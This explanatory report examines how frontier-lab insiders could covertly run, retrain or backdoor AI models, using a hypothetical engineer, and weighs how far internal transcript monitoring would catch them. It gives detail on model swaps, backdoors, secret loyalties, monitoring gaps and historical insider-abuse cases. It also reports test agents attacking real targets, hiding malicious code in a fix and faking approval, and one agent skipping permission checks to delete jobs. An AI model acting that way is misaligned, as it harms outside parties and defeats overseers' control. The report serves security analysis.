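# Covert use of and tampering with AI models by insiders at frontier labs

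## What an insider at an AI lab can reach

An insider at an AI lab is anyone with legitimate access to its systems, whether an employee, a contractor or an executive. The labs that matter most here are the frontier labs, which build the most capable general-purpose models and include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. The familiar danger is that an insider steals a copy of a model, but insiders can also abuse a model without taking it out of the lab. They can covertly run it on the lab's own computers for private ends, retrain a copy to serve their personal goals, or tamper with a model that other people will rely on.

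A model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to what a user types. An automated process called training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model does better on a huge stock of examples. Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training, so the lab's storage also holds earlier versions of a finished model. RAND, an American research organisation, treats the weights as the crown jewels of an AI company, because an attacker who obtains them can abuse the model with almost no restraint. Some of the lab's own staff already have access to them.

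When a lab offers a model to users, it adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before any user's message. It usually also adds separate filters that block certain requests or answers. Two Anthropic models of 2026, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own document. An insider who can load the weights directly can leave the safeguards out.

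### From raw text to a released model

Labs do not generally publish which jobs carry which permissions, but the work at each stage implies a good deal.

The first thing an insider can reach is the training data. Labs gather text from the public web with automated crawlers, and add code and other material. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider a model with five trillion weights, which by a common rule of thumb would train on about 100 trillion tokens, or word fragments. Nobody reads more than a tiny fraction of that, so labs sort it with software filters. The staff who run the filters can read the data, add to it, remove from it and change what the filters let through. Banerjee and Aarne suggest splitting the filters among several teams so that no one person understands the whole system, but they acknowledge that this would slow the work and leave very few people with the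 full picture.

Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, turns the data into a model that can continue any text but does not yet behave like an assistant. The engineers in charge control the training code and settings, and can read and copy each checkpoint as it appears.

Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Much of it is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes how xAI taught the model when to refuse. xAI first fine-tuned it on worked examples that reason through the refusal policy. It then applied reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights according to scores for the model's answers, using both harmless and harmful requests. Post-training staff choose the examples, write the scoring rules and start the training runs. Because their datasets come mostly from private sources, Banerjee and Aarne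 conclude that poisoning them (slipping in material that teaches something the developer did not intend) usually takes an insider. By contrast, an outsider can poison pre-training data by publishing text where a crawler will find it. Outsiders can sometimes reach post-training too, though, through the thumbs-up ratings that some labs use to train their models.

Post-training also brings in the largest and least known group of insiders, the contractors who rate and probe a model's answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that roughly 50,000 of them worked on Anthropic's feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Outside vendors vetted them. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models, though they had no access to the weights. After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors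 had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets a program call a model directly, and had used models outside their assigned work. They did not take any weights, but the models they used included Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable.

Labs build helpful-only models, internal versions that follow instructions without the usual refusals, so that evaluators can test before release what a model could do if misused. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) says the company makes one for each production model it tests. It uses them to measure dangerous knowledge in fields such as biology, to produce training data for its filters and to simulate expert users in other tests. When Anthropic checked the then-current version, it found almost no overt refusals, even where the system prompt told the model to refuse. Anyone with permission to run such a model has something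 the public cannot get. That group can include people outside the company, because Anthropic also lets outside organisations test unreleased models with reduced safeguards, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

Staff at AI labs can use models before the public can, including some that may never be released. Anthropic's staff had Claude Opus 4.6 before customers did, and used it in research, model training and security, both with and without a human operator at hand. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company does not plan to release a more powerful model, Model 2. According to SiliconANGLE, staff use Model 2 heavily to write software and generate training data, so an employee who directs it may also be shaping later models. A lab can have many unreleased models. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden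 AI Frontier* recounts how a US government staffer accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models in July 2025. Controls on internal use are recent. At the end of August 2026, Anthropic was still building a safeguard against employees accidentally running agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) with weaker protections than its new standard.

At release, engineers load the approved checkpoint onto the public-facing servers, and other staff write the system prompt and set the filters. These people may never train a model, but they decide which weights run and what instructions the model gets.

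In the February report, Anthropic says that a second employee must approve any request for access to model weights. It also says that its protections do not aim to stop "sophisticated insiders", whom it defines as people who have persistent access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. It says that defending against them would take more investment in security than it has made so far. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wrote in August that weight security was still at the same level. The debate around *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* was partly about whether employees of Amazon or Google, whose data centres process the weights, count as insiders.

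### Private use, private retraining and tampering

Suppose a frontier lab employs an engineer named Ruben on its post-training team. He has permissions suited to his job, which let him load checkpoints, run the helpful-only model, start fine-tuning runs on the lab's computers and add examples to the dataset for the next release. He also trades shares and has debts.

The simplest thing Ruben can do is use a model for his own ends. One evening he has the helpful-only model look for weaknesses in the computer systems of a company whose shares he has bet against. The model works as its makers intended and its weights don't change, so the only illegitimate part is his purpose, which only he knows.

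An insider who uses a lab's model for his own trading might want a version better suited to it. In private retraining, he copies a checkpoint into his own folder on the lab's machines and fine-tunes the copy until it serves his trading and has lost any remaining tendency to refuse. The official model is unchanged, but the lab is now hosting, at its own expense, a second model that it doesn't know about and whose goals it didn't choose.

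Tampering affects people other than the insider. Ruben adds examples to the shared dataset so that the next public model describes a company he has invested in slightly too favourably, and users take its advice as neutral. He could get the same result by replacing the approved model on the public servers with his retrained copy, which Banerjee and Aarne call a model swap. Private retraining can therefore be preparation for tampering.

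These acts differ from theft because the weights stay inside the lab, which is also why many existing defences do little against them. Several of the controls that Anthropic lists for its weights are meant to stop them from leaving. Limits on outgoing data make moving a file of several terabytes slow and conspicuous, and other rules keep weights out of storage beyond the company's perimeter. Ruben triggers none of these controls, because he takes home only a few pages of text from a night of private use. A stolen model might turn up on a stranger's computer, but his acts need not leave any external trace, meaning evidence that somebody outside the lab holds and that he cannot alter. Anthropic's security monitoring does apply to him, since it aims to catch malicious employees as well as outside hackers. The second approver might also ask why he wants a checkpoint, but he has a good answer,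 because he needs it for his work.

### Confidentiality and integrity

Information security has long distinguished confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (data and systems stay authentic and uncorrupted) and availability (the service keeps running). Banerjee and Aarne apply these terms to AI, where stealing a model's weights violates confidentiality and planting a hidden behaviour in it violates integrity. They judge that the market already takes care of availability, since outages cost money, and that confidentiality is getting more attention, largely through RAND's work on weight theft. Integrity has no comparable framework of threats and security levels.

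Ruben's tampering is an integrity attack. His private use is harder to classify, because he reveals no secret and modifies nothing. His private retraining produces an unauthorised model, but only he relies on it. A lab could therefore keep its weights secret and its public model free of tampering and still miss both the private use and the retraining. In these two cases, the rule he breaks is closer to the one an accountant breaks by using a client's funds overnight. He was authorised to handle the asset, but not for his own purposes.

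Among integrity attacks, Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage from subversion. Sabotage makes a model less intelligent, less able to act on its own or more expensive to run, and they expect ordinary performance tests to reveal it fairly easily. Subversion makes the model advance the attacker's interests. The mildest form they describe is a consistent political slant, which evaluators can find by asking enough political questions. A backdoor is harder to find because the planted behaviour appears only in response to a particular trigger, which may not occur during testing. The most extreme form they describe is a secret loyalty, in which a model covertly works for one actor across many situations without needing a trigger.

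Whether damage to a model counts as sabotage or subversion depends on whom it serves. Making a coding model worse at programming in general is sabotage. If the model writes insecure code only when it detects a government project, Banerjee and Aarne class that as a backdoor, and hence as subversion, because the faults are useful to someone. The backdoored model's average score on a programming test could still look normal.

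### Kinds of insider and their motives

Banerjee and Aarne name four types of attacker who might target a model's integrity: nation-states, insiders, AI agents with their own goals, and terrorist organisations. They consider nation-states the most likely and insiders moderately likely. These two categories overlap when a foreign intelligence service recruits an employee. The ratings are judgements based on motive and opportunity, not on a count of known cases.

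Banerjee and Aarne list recruitment by a foreign service, ideology and personal grievance as motives for insiders. They also distinguish insiders by rank. Executives can override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence the reviews that might expose them. A sudden jump in what AI can do might tempt some of them to keep that power for themselves. Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Volkswagen's emissions fraud and Enron as precedents. In each case leaders deceived the public from inside a company, though none involved tampering with an AI model. Junior researchers and engineers, such as Ruben, have less authority but more direct contact with the data, the training code and the weights, and fewer people watch what they do.

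Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) treats the leaders of AI projects as the main insider threat. Its argument concerns future systems far more capable than those of 2025. Today a chief executive who wanted to corrupt a model would need help from engineers, any of whom might refuse or tell others. Once AI systems do the engineering and obey the chief executive, that help is no longer needed. Forethought therefore recommends security that holds even against senior executives, including controls on their access to models without guardrails. How dangerous executives are compared with engineers depends a good deal on how much of a lab's work its models do.

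The list of insider motives omits money. Banerjee and Aarne do discuss criminal groups, but set them aside because corrupting a model pays poorly compared with ransomware or stealing the weights. They describe an attacker who biases a model's financial advice and trades ahead of it, but judge the scheme too uncertain to justify the technical effort. That reasoning is fair for an outsider, who must first break in, but weaker for Ruben, who already has access as an employee. It hardly applies to private use, where he doesn't need to corrupt anything.

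Anthropic has argued that the danger from deliberate tampering is low because a capable backdoor is hard to insert without detection and few people would want to cause a catastrophe, since most act in their own interest. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) summarises this argument from the company's August risk report and finds it unsatisfying. thezvi objected that a person can plant a flaw for a limited purpose and get a much worse result than intended. Self-interest makes Ruben unlikely to want a catastrophe, but it is also his whole reason for wanting a model that favours his shares.

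## Running a lab's models on its own computers for private ends

In a private run, someone signs in, asks a model to do some work and reads the answer, as a lab's staff do every day. Ruben does the same on the evening he has the helpful-only model look for weaknesses in the computer systems of the company he has bet against.

### From sign-in to result

Ruben uses his own staff account. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists hardware security keys and checks on each device among the company's controls. These confirm that Ruben is the person at the keyboard, but they can't show what he intends to do.

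Next, the insider needs a model to run. Labs typically keep models loaded on shared servers, and staff can send requests to a named version, much as a customer's program does through the public service. He can also submit a job to the lab's scheduling software to get chips and load a chosen checkpoint onto them. A job can run versions that nobody is currently serving, but it uses chips that colleagues may be waiting for, and at Anthropic any request for the weights goes to a second employee.

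Looking for weaknesses takes many steps, so Ruben uses agents instead of single requests. Software carries out the actions each agent's model chooses, such as running a command or opening a web page, and feeds the results back until the model finishes the task. An agent can also start other agents, so one instruction from Ruben can set 30 running.

A published example shows roughly how much computing this takes. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. The agents generated 130 billion tokens, or nearly 150,000 per agent per hour. At that pace, Ruben's 30 agents would produce about 35 million tokens in an eight-hour night, all at the lab's expense, and he would take away a page or two of text.

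Ruben's run can leave several records inside the lab. The sign-in system logs his account and the time, the servers log which model he called and how much he used it, and the scheduler logs any chips he reserved. The most revealing is the transcript, which holds his instructions, the model's replies and each action the agents took. Ruben's transcripts would name the company he is betting against. Anyone who read them and knew about his shares would understand at once what he was doing, but his employer has no particular reason to know what shares he owns.

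### What unreleased and unrestricted models add

Public models already do a great deal, so how much an insider gains from the internal ones depends on what he is after.

Hacking is the private use that benefits most. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran one security challenge 122 times on several models with internet access and their normal safeguards off. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the models attacked real targets in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 separate actions. In the most serious one, an agent offered an open-source project a genuine bug fix with malicious code hidden inside, then used a second account to fake approval for it. Nobody had asked for attacks on outsiders, and someone who wanted them would presumably get more of them, and better aimed ones.

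Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers malicious use by outsiders that the company found between December 2025 and August 2026. Every case involved its less capable Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, and none involved Fable or Mythos, whose safeguards sharply limit harmful hacking. This is weaker evidence for the safeguards than it looks, because Mythos 5 was available by invitation only and few criminals can have had the chance to try it. An insider who can run a helpful-only version of such a model avoids both the safeguards and the need for an invitation.

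For political work, how much an insider gains from using an internal model depends more on the task. Any public model will draft a speech or summarise a poll. Someone who wants a public model to invent hundreds of voters to argue online may meet refusals, and the provider can cut off the customer. Anthropic says it disrupted the activity in each of its cases. An insider who runs the same campaign on an internal model avoids the refusals, and the teams that look for abusive customers may not be monitoring colleagues.

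A trader wants a model that other traders don't have. Refusals hardly matter to him, since no safeguard stops a model from reading company accounts. According to thezvi's reading of Anthropic's risk report, the company's unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can stand in for the company's own researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. However, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general capability index, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress while suspecting that the index understates the lead. A month's lead might be worth something in a market where everyone else uses the public models, but nobody has published evidence that it is.

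All of these users also get free computing, which may matter more than the choice of model. Running thirty agents every night would be a serious expense for a private person.

### The activity around a private run

The best figures on internal activity come from Anthropic. In September 2026, the company released a set of measurements, some of which covered how well people oversee AI agents (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Pistillo and colleagues take two numbers from that publication, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company at any one time. Each week, its automated monitors, which are themselves AI models, flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts as potentially harmful.

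According to Anthropic's August risk report, people read about 50 transcripts a week. Other AI systems choose these by filtering and summarising the flags. People therefore see about one flag in 2,000.

Anthropic doesn't publish the total number of transcripts, but it says the monitors flag one or two in every thousand. From this, Pistillo and colleagues infer that there are 50 to 100 million transcripts a week on the company's most-used internal platform alone, and that people read roughly one in every one to two million of them. For OpenAI, Pistillo and colleagues derive a higher rate from the company's own reporting, with a person reviewing between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its internal coding agents' transcripts.

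Suppose that Ruben works at a lab with Anthropic's numbers and keeps 30 agents running for a whole week. They make up a thousandth of the agents at work. If they are typical in other ways, they also account for a thousandth of everything else:

| Per week | Whole lab | Ruben's 30 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 50–100 million | 50,000–100,000 |
| Transcripts flagged by monitors | 100,000 | 100 |
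| Transcripts read by people | 50 | 0.05 |

At this rate, a person would read one of his transcripts about once every 20 weeks. This estimate is rough, because the counts of agents and transcripts may not cover exactly the same activity, and because the filters don't flag transcripts at random. Hacking would probably set off more flags than ordinary programming. If it set off ten times as many, and each flag were just as likely to be read by a person, someone would read one of his transcripts about every two weeks. An analysis of company accounts might set off fewer flags than average.

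Even then, the reader would be looking for misconduct by the model, not by the person using it. Anthropic describes these monitors in the part of its risk report that deals with misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developer's intentions. That part considers eight routes to catastrophe, listed by thezvi, and in all of them the model itself causes the harm. They include a model sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of its successors, and copying itself out of the lab. The people who read the 50 transcripts are researchers in AI control, a field that studies how to contain models that may be untrustworthy.

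Ruben's agents do exactly what an authorised employee tells them to do. A reviewer who opened one of his hacking transcripts would see a capable agent probing a company's servers on instructions, and a lab that tests its models' hacking skills produces many similar transcripts. To see the problem, the reviewer would have to ask whether the company had agreed to the test and which project it belonged to. The transcripts of the share analysis might contain nothing odd.

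The same sort of monitoring can work quickly when a model, rather than a person, breaks the rules. Pistillo and colleagues cite an incident at OpenAI in which an agent found an unapproved way to reach a chatbot outside the company. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and staff stopped the run two and a half hours after that. The human reviewers' reliability is less certain. Apollo has tested automated monitors at both companies by planting problems for them to find, but neither company has published a comparable test of the people who read the flags.

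Monitoring of internal use is also incomplete. Anthropic monitors everything from some of the tools that staff use but only a sample from others. At the end of August, it said it had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its frontier models.

A lab could look for unusual people instead of unusual models, and Anthropic's security controls include a search for anomalies. OpenAI reports that its research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday, so an engineer with 30 agents running day and night would be well above average there. But usage varies widely between projects, and the Navier–Stokes run alone used more than 300 times as many agents as Ruben does. A lab might have reason to ask why so many agents are running in one person's name, but Ruben could again use his job to give a good answer.

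Stored transcripts become much more useful once somebody knows what to look for. Anthropic searched about 481 million of them to identify four security tests in which its models had reached the open internet (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). After discovering that its contractors' conversations had run without biological-weapons filters, the company had a model read every message people had sent in that period. The Next Web reports that the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. Most of the rest came from deliberate tests, and staff read the other 62. If someone reported Ruben, a search for the name of the company he had bet against might find his transcripts within hours.

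Without a tip, nobody would know which name to search for. thezvi points out that Anthropic did not notice earlier incidents, in which its models hacked real websites during tests, until events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. The records may also have gaps. The setting that turned off the contractors' filters stopped the system from recording flags, so reviewers saw nothing from that traffic for eleven months.

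### How diverted computing has come to light

People used their employers' computers for private ends long before AI agents existed. Many of the known cases involve cryptocurrency mining, because it turns spare computing power directly into money. Miners run calculations on a computer and receive digital coins in return.

Joshua Armbrust resigned from Digital River, an American e-commerce company, in February 2020 and mined cryptocurrency on the company's accounts between December 2020 and May 2021, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Minnesota, in *Minnesota Man Pleads Guilty in “Cryptojacking” Scheme*. He was no longer strictly an insider by then. The mining added about $45,000 to Digital River's cloud bills and earned him less than $6,000, so it would have lost money if he had paid for the computing himself. The bills came from an outside company and included computing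 that Digital River hadn't ordered, but the mining still continued for about five months.

Cryptocurrency mining can also leave equipment behind. A technical manager at the wind-farm operator Nordex connected three mining rigs and two other cryptocurrency devices to the company's network in the Netherlands between August and November 2022. Cluley (2025), in *Wind farm worker sentenced after turning turbines into a secret crypto mine*, writes that Nordex found them shortly after dealing with a ransomware attack, which may be why people were looking closely at the network. A Dutch court sentenced the manager to 120 hours of community service and ordered him to pay Nordex about €4,156 in damages.

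The case closest to a frontier lab in its secrecy comes from Russia, where in February 2018 the authorities arrested several scientists for trying to mine bitcoin on one of the country's most powerful supercomputers. The scientists worked at the Federal Nuclear Center in Sarov, which works on nuclear warheads. One of them, Denis Baykov, was later fined 450,000 roubles. Cluley doesn't explain how the centre caught them, but the case shows that tight security around a site doesn't stop insiders from trying to use its machines for themselves.

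An algorithm engineer in Beijing deleted 89 terabytes of his company's AI models and training data to free up server space for personal use, according to OECD's *Engineer Deliberately Deletes 89TB of AI Data, Halting Company Projects*. The loss crippled the company's research, and a court sent him to prison and ordered him to pay damages. The entry is an AI-generated summary of news coverage, so some details may be wrong, and it doesn't describe how he was caught. But a company will investigate when its projects suddenly stop. If the engineer had used empty space instead, his private use might have gone on for much longer.

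*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a similar incident at the company that year, apparently with no improper motive. An employee whose AI use the company wasn't logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started others that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Colleagues found the agents only because the jobs had vanished. Anthropic believes that agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely stop agents from skipping the checks. Its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

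Contractors and outsiders, rather than a lab's own employees, have also used a restricted model without authorisation. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that members of a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos regularly since the day Anthropic announced its limited release. Bloomberg's source said they weren't using it for cybersecurity, and supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic told SiliconANGLE (2026) that it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor's systems.

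It's unclear whether this is the same incident as the one involving contractors with the API key. Both came to light in April and involved a vendor, but Anthropic doesn't mention a forum in its account of the contractors. The contractors could access the models for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks they could use Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of receiving the outside tip.

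## How insiders at technology firms and intelligence agencies abused privileged access

Few public cases involve AI lab employees deliberately misusing a model, but technology firms and intelligence agencies have a longer history of insider abuse. Like AI lab employees, their staff have powerful access for legitimate reasons, and some have used it to read an ex-partner's email, find out who was talking to a reporter, or identify critics of a foreign government.

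### Spying on partners and acquaintances

The inspector general of the NSA (2013), the American agency that intercepts foreign communications, gave Senator Charles Grassley a list of 12 proven cases of deliberate misuse since the start of 2003. The people involved could search intercepted calls and messages, and at least four also set the system to collect from a new phone number. At least seven spied on a spouse, a partner or an ex. One service member searched a country's phone numbers to practise the language.

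The abuse lasted anywhere from a moment to several years. From about 1998 to 2003, one employee used nine phone numbers to collect foreign women's calls, which he listened to. He stopped only after a woman he was sleeping with, who also worked for the US government, told another government employee that she suspected him, and that person reported it. A review of search logs caught a service member four days after he looked up six email addresses of a former girlfriend on his first day with access. Another employee's search went unnoticed for seven years, until he admitted before a lie detector test in 2011 that he had looked up his girlfriend's phone number in 2004.

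The consequences were mostly mild. Seven of the nine civilians resigned or retired before the agency could discipline them, and the other two received reprimands, one with a ten-day suspension. Two of the three service members lost rank and half their pay for two months, and the third lost access to the database. Investigators referred six of the 12 cases to the Justice Department, which declined to prosecute one. The inspector general reported no prosecutions in the others.

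In 2010, Google fired David Barksdale, a site reliability engineer. Engineers in this role keep a service running and usually need wide access to its systems. Barksdale had access to databases of emails and chat logs, according to CRN's *Google Engineer Fired In Teen Cyber-Stalking, Privacy Flap*, and allegedly used it to spy on four teenagers he had met through a Seattle technology group. The Independent's *Google engineer fired for snooping on emails* says the company dismissed him after children and parents complained, by which time the spying had reportedly gone on for months. Google confirmed that it had fired him for breaking its privacy rules and promised to monitor staff more closely. It declined to confirm the details, which came from the gossip site Gawker, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google fires employee for snooping on users*.

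### Tracking journalists and dissidents

Some insiders abuse their access to benefit their company, or to do what they think will benefit it. Uber staff had an internal tracking tool called God View that displayed riders' personal information. A manager used it to track a reporter's location, according to Business Insider's *Uber agrees to outside audits of its privacy program*. After press reports about the tool in November 2014, Uber announced that specialists were continuously monitoring staff access to accounts.

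The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection regulator, later alleged that this was untrue. Its 2018 complaint, *In the Matter of Uber Technologies, Inc*, described an automated monitoring system that Uber built in December 2014 but never equipped to cover its thousands of workers. Uber stopped using it in about August 2015. Over the next nine months, the company was slow to follow up alerts from the replacement system. For roughly the first six of those months, Uber monitored access only to the accounts of a few prominent insiders, such as its executives, unless an employee reported a colleague. Keller and Heckman's *Uber Settles with FTC Over Allegations of False Privacy and Security Claims* records that Uber paid a $20,000 penalty in New York over God View and later agreed to 20 years of outside audits.

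In the summer of 2022, members of the internal audit team at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, misused their access while looking for employees who had leaked information to the press. They looked up journalists' personal data, including IP addresses, which can indicate roughly where a device is, to see whether the journalists had been in contact with TikTok employees. The New York Times' *ByteDance inquiry finds employees obtained data of U.S. TikTok users* (2022) reported that two journalists were among the people affected.

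ByteDance hired an outside law firm after Forbes alleged that ByteDance employees planned to track some Americans through TikTok. According to *TikTok's latest data privacy blunder will 'significantly' undermine public trust* (Wagner, 2022), the firm discovered the lookups. Three members of the team lost their jobs, a fourth resigned, and ByteDance reorganised the team.

The abuse at Twitter served a foreign government. Ahmad Abouammo managed media partnerships in the Middle East and North Africa, and could see users' email addresses and phone numbers although his job didn't require it. According to FBI agent Letitia Wu, in *Criminal Complaint* (2019), a Saudi official gave him a luxury watch in London, and within a week he began looking up a prominent critic of the Saudi royal family, which he did repeatedly between December 2014 and February 2015. He received at least $300,000 in total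 from the official.

Ali Alzabarah, a site reliability engineer at the same company, could see far more. Wu alleges that he looked up over 6,000 users between 21 May and 18 November 2015, about 5,500 of them on one day in June. His job involved keeping the site running and gave him no reason to open individual accounts. He kept looking up users for five months after that day in June, even while on leave in Saudi Arabia.

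An outside warning apparently stopped Alzabarah. In late 2015, Western intelligence officials told Twitter that Saudi agents had been cultivating him, according to a New York Times investigation quoted in Mediaite's *Stunning NYT Report Reveals Saudi Troll Farm, Suspected Saudi ‘Mole’ at Twitter*. The news surprised executives. On 2 December, Twitter confronted him, took his laptop and escorted him out of the building. He said he had acted out of curiosity. The next morning he left for Saudi Arabia.

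Twitter's own inquiry found no evidence that Alzabarah had given data to the Saudis, Engadget (2018) reported. The FBI later found evidence in the Saudi official's email account. On 6 June 2015, Alzabarah looked up four users at around midday. About five hours later, the official saved a note describing the same four people, which included one user's last sign-in from earlier that day. Twitter could tell from its records that Alzabarah had opened the accounts, but the evidence of what he did with the information was outside the company.

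Prosecutors charged both men in November 2019. They believed Alzabarah was in Saudi Arabia by then, according to the Justice Department's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot*. Abouammo received a three-and-a-half-year sentence and left prison in June 2025, the Star-Telegram reported. A year later, the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors had chosen the wrong place to bring one of the charges against him, for giving the FBI a fake invoice (Bloomberg Government, *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight*, 2026). Twitter restricted user data to staff whose duties required access.

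### The theft from the CIA's unmonitored network

Joshua Schulte wrote hacking tools for the CIA and for a time administered one of the servers that developers used to build them. In April 2016, after being transferred because of a dispute with a colleague, he restored his own administrator rights over a project he no longer worked on. The agency noticed and warned him, and managers ordered that such rights be moved from developers to another division.

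The warning did not stop Schulte, because he had secretly left an administrator session open. On the evening of 20 April he used it to copy the division's entire archive of tools from the backups, return the network to its earlier state and delete hundreds of log files. The Justice Department's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* gives this account, based on evidence at his trials. WikiLeaks began publishing the files in March 2017, nearly 11 months after the theft. The 40-year sentence covered espionage, hacking and other crimes, including child pornography offences.

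This was a theft, unlike the acts involving AI models that this report covers, but the CIA's review of it is unusually frank about what happens when records are missing. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) found that the network did not monitor user activity and had no robust way to audit its servers, though it met all the agency's requirements at the time. As a result, the task force could say only that the thief had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data.

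The CIA learned of the loss from WikiLeaks. The task force wrote that if the thief had given the files to a hostile state instead, "we might still be unaware of the loss". It said the same was true of the vast majority of data on the systems that the agency's operational units ran for themselves.

### How the cases came to light

The table shows what first exposed each case, as far as the public record allows.

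| Route of discovery | NSA cases | Other organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Routine log review | 4 | None |
| Victim's complaint | None | Google |
| Colleague's report | 1 (passing on a victim's suspicion) | None |
| Confession or polygraph test | 5 | None |
| Outside tip or investigation | None | Twitter, ByteDance |
| Publication | None | Uber, CIA |
| Not stated | 2 | None |

Of the five cases outside the NSA, publication exposed two, and outside tips or investigations exposed another two. ByteDance arguably counts as a third case exposed by publication, since its law firm started work because of the Forbes story. Log review and confession recur only at the NSA, where together they account for nine of the 12 cases. A victim's suspicion played a part in two cases, one at Google and one at the NSA.

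Log review uncovered four of the cases, all in the year of the search. This was easier because the NSA may search only for certain purposes, so a reviewer who sees an American ex-girlfriend's email address among the searches has good reason to ask questions. Twitter also logged Alzabarah's searches, but that did not stop him from opening thousands of accounts in a day.

The confessions are partly a result of intelligence agencies giving their staff polygraph tests. Three of the five came before, during or as a result of one. American law bars most private employers from requiring such tests, so a lab could not simply copy the practice.

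### Why known cases cannot give a rate of abuse

The NSA confirmed 12 cases of abuse in a little under 11 years, or about one a year, but more may have gone undetected. If the agency caught every case, there were 12. If it caught one in ten, there were about 120, and if it caught one in a hundred, about 1,200. The inspector general's list is equally consistent with all three possibilities. The letter also didn't include the number of people with access or the number of searches they made, so it can't be used to calculate a rate of abuse per person or per search.

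The confessions show that the other checks missed some abuse, for seven years in one case and about two in another. They don't reveal how much abuse remained undetected, because they leave out anyone who lied successfully or was never asked.

Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. If few are marked, the lake must hold many more. The NSA could in principle estimate undetected abuse the same way, treating log reviews and polygraph tests as the two catches and counting the cases that both found. But the letter gives at most one means of detection for each case, so there is no overlap to count. The two checks also aren't independent, since an employee who resigns after a log review never takes the next polygraph test.

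Some kinds of abuse are also easier to discover than others. Someone who listens to calls for five years gives other people many more chances to notice than someone who makes one search and tells nobody. The table covers only the abuses that organisations found, and the ones they missed may be quite different.

The public doesn't hear about every case that an organisation finds. When Google confirmed that it had fired Barksdale, it acknowledged firing another employee for the same sort of breach. A former Twitter executive told BuzzFeed News that the company's general counsel had described the Saudi affair and then said never to talk about it. Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident who believes he was one of the people Alzabarah looked up, received an email from Twitter blaming a "bug" for exposing his details. The NSA's list became public because a senator asked for it.

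### How far the comparison with AI labs holds

Frontier labs have started to report their own insider cases, though these concern company secrets and nobody involved is accused of misusing a model. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers after an internal security investigation concluded that they had mishandled confidential information, according to *OpenAI fires workers over mishandling sensitive data* (The News International, 2026). They had allegedly shared it with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). *OpenAI fires Saudi employee accused of planting a bug* (Wheatley, 2026) then reported that the company had dismissed an employee it suspected of bugging its executive conference room.

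The comparison is weakest when it comes to victims. Someone whose email an insider reads may notice that the insider knows too much, particularly if he boasts about it, as Barksdale reportedly did to the teenagers. If Ruben has a model analyse a company's accounts before he buys its shares, he hasn't looked anyone up. If he has it hack the company, the company is a victim and might discover the break-in, but it would see an unknown attacker and have no obvious reason to suspect an AI lab. Tampering may affect millions of people, each of whom sees only a plausible answer to their own question.

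This difference is smaller than it appears, because victims in the older cases were not very good at exposing abuse. Alzabarah opened thousands of people's accounts, yet Twitter seems to have found out only when intelligence officials alerted it. One critic complained to Twitter in September 2015, while Alzabarah was looking him up, that someone had hacked his account. Twitter agreed that the account appeared to be compromised, but Alzabarah kept his access for another two months.

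Records of data lookups are also easier to judge than records of model use. A typical entry contains the employee's name, the person looked up and the time, and these details are often enough to make a search look wrong. Software can also block some searches. The NSA employee who looked up his girlfriend in 2004 also tried his own home number, but the system blocked the search because the number belonged to an American. No equally simple rule separates Ruben's share analysis from a legitimate test of how well a model reads company accounts.

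Whether a log shows who did something depends on how the organisation sets up its accounts. According to the FTC, until about September 2014 Uber let all its engineers and programs use a single shared key that gave full control over one store of sensitive data. Developers at the CIA shared administrator passwords. In both places, an investigator could have found a suspicious log entry without being able to tell who was behind it. A lab would have the same problem if several engineers ran agents from a shared account.

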